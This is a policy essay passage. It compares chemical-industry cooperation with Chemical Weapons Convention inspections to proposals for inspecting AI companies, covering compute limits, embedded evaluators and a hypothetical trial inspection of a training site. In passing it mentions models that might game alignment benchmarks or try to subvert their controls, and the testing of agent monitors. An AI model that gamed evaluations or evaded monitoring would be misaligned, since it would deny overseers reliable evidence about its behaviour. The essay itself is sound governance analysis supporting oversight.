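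After the signing, diplomats worked out the detailed procedures in a Preparatory Commission in The Hague. American companies wanted simple forms, limited to the information inspectors needed. Krutzsch thought governments too often used this stage to rewrite the treaty. He complained that inspectors later had to hand over copies of their notebooks, that governments demanded software limiting what the inspectors' instruments would reveal, and that some governments would not let samples leave their countries.

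### Ratification in the United States

The CMA lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, for commercial as well as public reasons. Three years after the treaty came into force, member countries would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. The CMA estimated that if the United States stayed out, up to $600 million a year in American export sales would be at risk. On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than required. The United States ratified it the next day, just before it came into force (Bureau of Export Administration, 1999).

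American plants did not receive inspectors for another three years. Congress had to pass a law first, and the detailed regulations for companies followed only in December 1999. Goldman (2002), a Commerce Department official, said his office had hosted 35 inspections since May 2000.

The *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation* (1998) met some of the companies' concerns, with sections on constitutional rights and the government's liability for damages. But it also allows the President to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. The Senate had already made that ban a condition of approving the convention.

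These limits weaken the treaty where it most needs to be strong. An outside laboratory matters most when a plant may have removed the evidence, but a foreign government that suspects a violation would now have to trust a laboratory in the country under inspection. The presidential veto also undercuts a rule the United States itself had proposed, that countries may not refuse challenge inspections.

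### Did the industry weaken the inspections?

The charge is partly true. Companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see, and the finished rules give companies notice, short visits and a say in where inspectors take samples. Tom Inch, who chaired the British government's advisory committee on the treaty, reported in his article alongside *The CWC and the BWC* that inspectors had not used chemical analysis in any routine inspection by late 2000. He explained that they had been broadly satisfied with what they had seen and heard, but he doubted that governments would ever have the will to use chemical analysis rigorously.

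The editors of the same issue defended the companies and blamed certain governments for the restrictions. They pointed out that American companies had reported only good experiences with inspectors. This is weak evidence, since a company would also be happy with an inspection that was too easy. Krutzsch's support counts for more, because he severely criticized how the treaty was working but did not blame the industry.

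The 1991 proposal is the best evidence against the charge. The companies asked for broader inspections than governments would accept, and the American government cut them back to protect its own military sites. The industry wanted inspections to cover many plants without going too deep into any one. This made them weaker at a single plant but stronger across the industry, because it was harder for a government to use an ordinary factory that nobody was watching.

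Defenders of the compromise can also argue that a stricter treaty might never have passed. In 1993 OTA warned that companies could set off a political backlash if they found the inspections too onerous. With only seven votes to spare in the Senate, industry opposition could plausibly have defeated the treaty, though nobody can prove it. But this argument justifies only the concessions that companies needed in order to support the treaty. Protection for trade secrets was clearly one of them. The presidential veto and the ban on exporting samples do not appear among the industry requests in OTA's main findings.

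### Inspections since then

By December 2000 the OPCW had carried out more than 900 inspections, nearly a third of them at industrial sites. Most companies that handle relevant chemicals now deal with the treaty through routine paperwork and an occasional visit. Around 2006 more than 640 American sites had to file declarations, and 97 per cent of them were open to inspection, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Fewer than 40 per cent of the treaty's members had by then passed the basic laws needed to implement it, and the US government wanted more of them to do so. Companies had asked since the early 1990s for the burden to fall evenly across countries.

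Inspectors had made 72 visits in Australia by 30 June 2024, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *Status of CWC Implementation in Australia*. Of these, 45 were to plants that make unlisted chemicals, the group of plants that the industry had wanted to bring into the system in 1991. Another seven were to Schedule 2 plants, and 12 were to one small research site for chemicals on Schedule 1, which lists the most dangerous ones.

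The chemical industry still takes part in discussions of the treaty. In 2008 its world federation, the International Council of Chemical Associations, submitted a paper called *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* to the treaty's second review conference. Governments also help companies prepare for inspections. The US Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, which covers the process from planning to the work after a visit.

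Challenge inspections took up much of the negotiations, but according to DFAT's *The Inspection Process*, none has ever taken place.

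## What the precedent offers for inspecting AI companies

### What AI proposals take from the Convention

Some proposals for international limits on AI already use the Convention as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would stop dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power. It cites the Convention and the OPCW alongside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, as examples of a general pattern in which legal rules, inspections and cooperation between governments support one another. The proposed system includes a registry of chips, checks on buyers and audits of the supply chain.

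*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Like the tonnage thresholds for scheduled chemicals, these limits tie the level of scrutiny to quantity. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, and challenge inspections would help find hidden ones.

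The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside a monitored facility. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, an undeclared cluster of 16 would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold, above which a run needs approval, and about five years to reach the upper one, above which runs are prohibited.

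These comparisons concern the OPCW as a finished institution. The Canberra conference is relevant to the earlier problem of getting companies to accept inspectors and help write the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They also list leaks of sensitive information and costs to industry among the agreement's drawbacks, both of which also worried the chemical companies.

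### Why the chemical companies cooperated

When the CMA endorsed the treaty in 1987, a ban looked likely whatever the industry did, and the alternative was a growing patchwork of export controls.

The ban itself cost the companies almost nothing, since they did not depend on chemical weapons for income. A few trade associations could speak for most of the Western industry, and a company could protect its main secrets during an inspection.

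A few years later, governments tried to add inspections to another weapons treaty and failed. That attempt offers a comparison, since nobody can rerun the 1980s with one of these conditions missing.

### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995, diplomats in Geneva negotiated a protocol under which states would declare relevant laboratories and plants and accept visits to them. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

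The main trade association of the American drug industry, PhRMA, had opposed routine and random visits to its members' plants. It preferred investigations only when another country had specific evidence of a breach. The chemical companies had asked for almost the reverse in their 1991 proposal. Trade secrets were harder for the drug companies to protect, because a production strain of a microbe can itself be the secret, and an inspector who takes a swab may carry away living cells that a competitor could study or grow.

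The US government had objections of its own. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the draft protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would do little to deter a country that wanted the weapons. He also said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The government wanted to protect its biodefence laboratories and worried that the protocol would undermine export controls.

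The argument about verification would have applied even if every drug company had welcomed inspectors, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a cheater can destroy a culture quickly and grow it again later. The industry's opposition probably made the protocol easier to reject, but industry support would probably not have saved it.

Drug companies did not sell biological weapons, and PhRMA was well able to speak for them. A harmless ban and a strong trade association were therefore not enough to win their support for inspections. Unlike the chemical companies, they did not face a treaty they could not stop or an alternative they feared more than inspections, and they were less confident that they could protect their secrets. The case does not show which of these differences mattered most, especially since the American government's own doubts helped make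 the treaty unlikely.

### How far AI companies are in the same position

AI companies face possible legislation in the United States rather than a nearly finished treaty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills or drafts that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies. None was law in early December 2026, but a company that expects one to pass has much the same reason to help with the details as the CMA had in 1987.

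It is less clear what worse alternative AI companies would avoid by accepting inspections. A company might prefer inspections to needing approval before it releases an advanced model, which another of the bills, the MONITOR Act, would require. But all three bills combine evaluations with a power to block models, so a company that accepted inspectors would still be subject to that power.

The closest parallel to a ban on mustard gas would be a ban on something AI companies do not want to sell. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would cost the companies much more and would be more like a ban on new pesticides. It would let people go on using existing models but prohibit new training above a set number of operations. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both of which are above that limit.

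Some companies support limits in principle. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. A company gives up little by supporting such a limit before anyone sets the number, much as chemical companies gave up little by condemning chemical warfare at Canberra. The precedent is more useful for rules that a company can obey while still selling its product, such as requirements to monitor AI agents or protect a model from theft.

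Six AI companies are working with the White House on outside audits, whereas the CMA had 175 members. Six companies can meet easily, but they have no long-established association to collect their views, and data pooled from so few competitors may still reveal what one of them is doing.

AI companies also have to worry about antitrust law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

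The chemical associations mostly asked governments for rules, and American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. A promise among competitors to develop their products more slowly is legally riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy. Joint advice on how inspectors should examine a data centre is therefore probably safer than a joint statement on the pace of research. A government could also help by convening the meetings, as Australia did, and keeping a record of them.

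Even willing companies would face a technical problem that the chemical industry did not have. Competent laboratories can agree on whether a sample contains thiodiglycol, whereas Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but she warns that training may simply have taught the models to game them.

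A recent assessment shows how much judgement is involved in evaluating the risks of AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's claims about the risks of AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the company's report and a great deal of other internal data, so better access alone would not necessarily have settled the matter. Counting chips is much easier, which is one reason to begin inspections with computing power.

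### Outside evaluators today

AI companies have already begun to admit outsiders. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team of six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories.

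OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving four organisations. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.

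The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more, and if OpenAI refuses, Transluce will report publicly what was refused. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and can request redactions. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce.

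Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has not released, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. This restriction is awkward because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they do not meet that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the programme as much more restrictive.

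*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, under a timetable set by the White House. They have until January to set standards for their internal controls and arrange reviews by their boards. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

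The evaluators can see some things that OPCW inspectors cannot. An inspector spends at most 96 hours at a thiodiglycol plant, while METR's team can follow decisions at Anthropic for months and talk to the people who make them. But an OPCW inspector arrives under a treaty, so the company cannot end the arrangement. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff. Gyges also questions METR's independence because, by METR's own account, some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies.

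The evaluators also lack common procedures. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Chemical companies and governments faced a similar gap in the 1980s and filled much of it through trial inspections.

### A trial inspection of an AI training site

Suppose a company trains models at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalent chips, and agrees with its government to hold a five-day trial inspection there.

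The company first declares how many chips the site has, how much electricity it used over the past 90 days, and every training run above 10²² operations in that period. It also declares one safety practice, such as monitoring all the AI agents working on its own software, so that the inspectors have a claim about the company's conduct as well as its computing power.

The inspectors count chips in randomly chosen halls and compare the declaration with electricity bills and logs of chip activity. At 400 trillion operations a second each, the chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If three per cent of that is missing from the logs, about 9 × 10²⁴ operations are unexplained, nine times what Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run. Bookkeeping at a thiodiglycol plant has the same weakness, because a small percentage of a large total can still matter. The inspectors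 therefore also pick individual jobs from the logs and ask engineers to show them what each one was for.

To test the monitoring, inspectors ask staff to run an agent with instructions to misbehave in some harmless way, then check whether the system raises an alarm and whether anybody responds. OpenAI and METR have already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors.

The company can keep inspectors from seeing its customers' data, the design of its models, and their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Its staff operate the model while the inspectors supply the questions and read the answers, much as workers at chemical plants took samples while inspectors watched. Staff could cheat by loading a less dangerous model. To make this harder, the company includes in its declaration a cryptographic hash of each saved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors watch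 staff recompute the hash before the test. A match proves that the file is the declared one, but the inspectors still need the logs to find out whether it is the one the company uses.

After the inspection, the inspectors write down what they checked, what they could not check and every request the company refused. The company adds its comments. The government receives the full report, and the public receives a version that marks each redaction. The inspectors also record the staff hours the inspection took, as Akzo did after its trial inspection in West Virginia, so that other companies can judge the burden.

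The trial would be much more valuable if, before the inspectors arrived, the government arranged with a few managers to carry out a training run and leave it out of the declaration. The trial could then show whether inspectors would catch a cheat, which Egypt's rehearsal at a chemical plant could not.

### Would companies design weak checks?

Companies that help write the rules will try to make them lenient. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the third of the bills before Congress, and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. So a company can voluntarily grant fairly generous access and still resist binding rules.

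Chemical companies advised on the treaty, but governments wrote it, and other delegations could study the results of trial inspections. An AI company that says an inspection procedure is impossible should likewise have to show this in a trial whose results others can read.

The companies' rivalry can help too. Like the chemical companies in 1991, AI companies have an interest in seeing their rivals inspected, and each knows where the others could hide something. Governments could ask each company how inspectors should check the others.

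Giving inspectors a power does not ensure that they use it. The Convention allowed OPCW inspectors to use chemical analysis, but by late 2000 they had not done so in any routine inspection. Rules for AI companies could require hands-on tests in a fixed share of visits, so that a test would not signal distrust and inspectors would not have to justify each one. The choice of inspectors also matters. Under the Convention, a government can reject individual inspectors in advance, but not after it receives notice of an inspection.

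Protection for secrets should limit what inspectors take away, but it should not let a company avoid the question. The METR report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research shows the difficulty. Anthropic redacted material that it said could help other developers move faster. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, but she refused to give the parliamentary committee the full text. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a reason not to publish something did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Chemical companies already accept such an arrangement. The OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential, but the company cannot withhold them from the OPCW or its own government.
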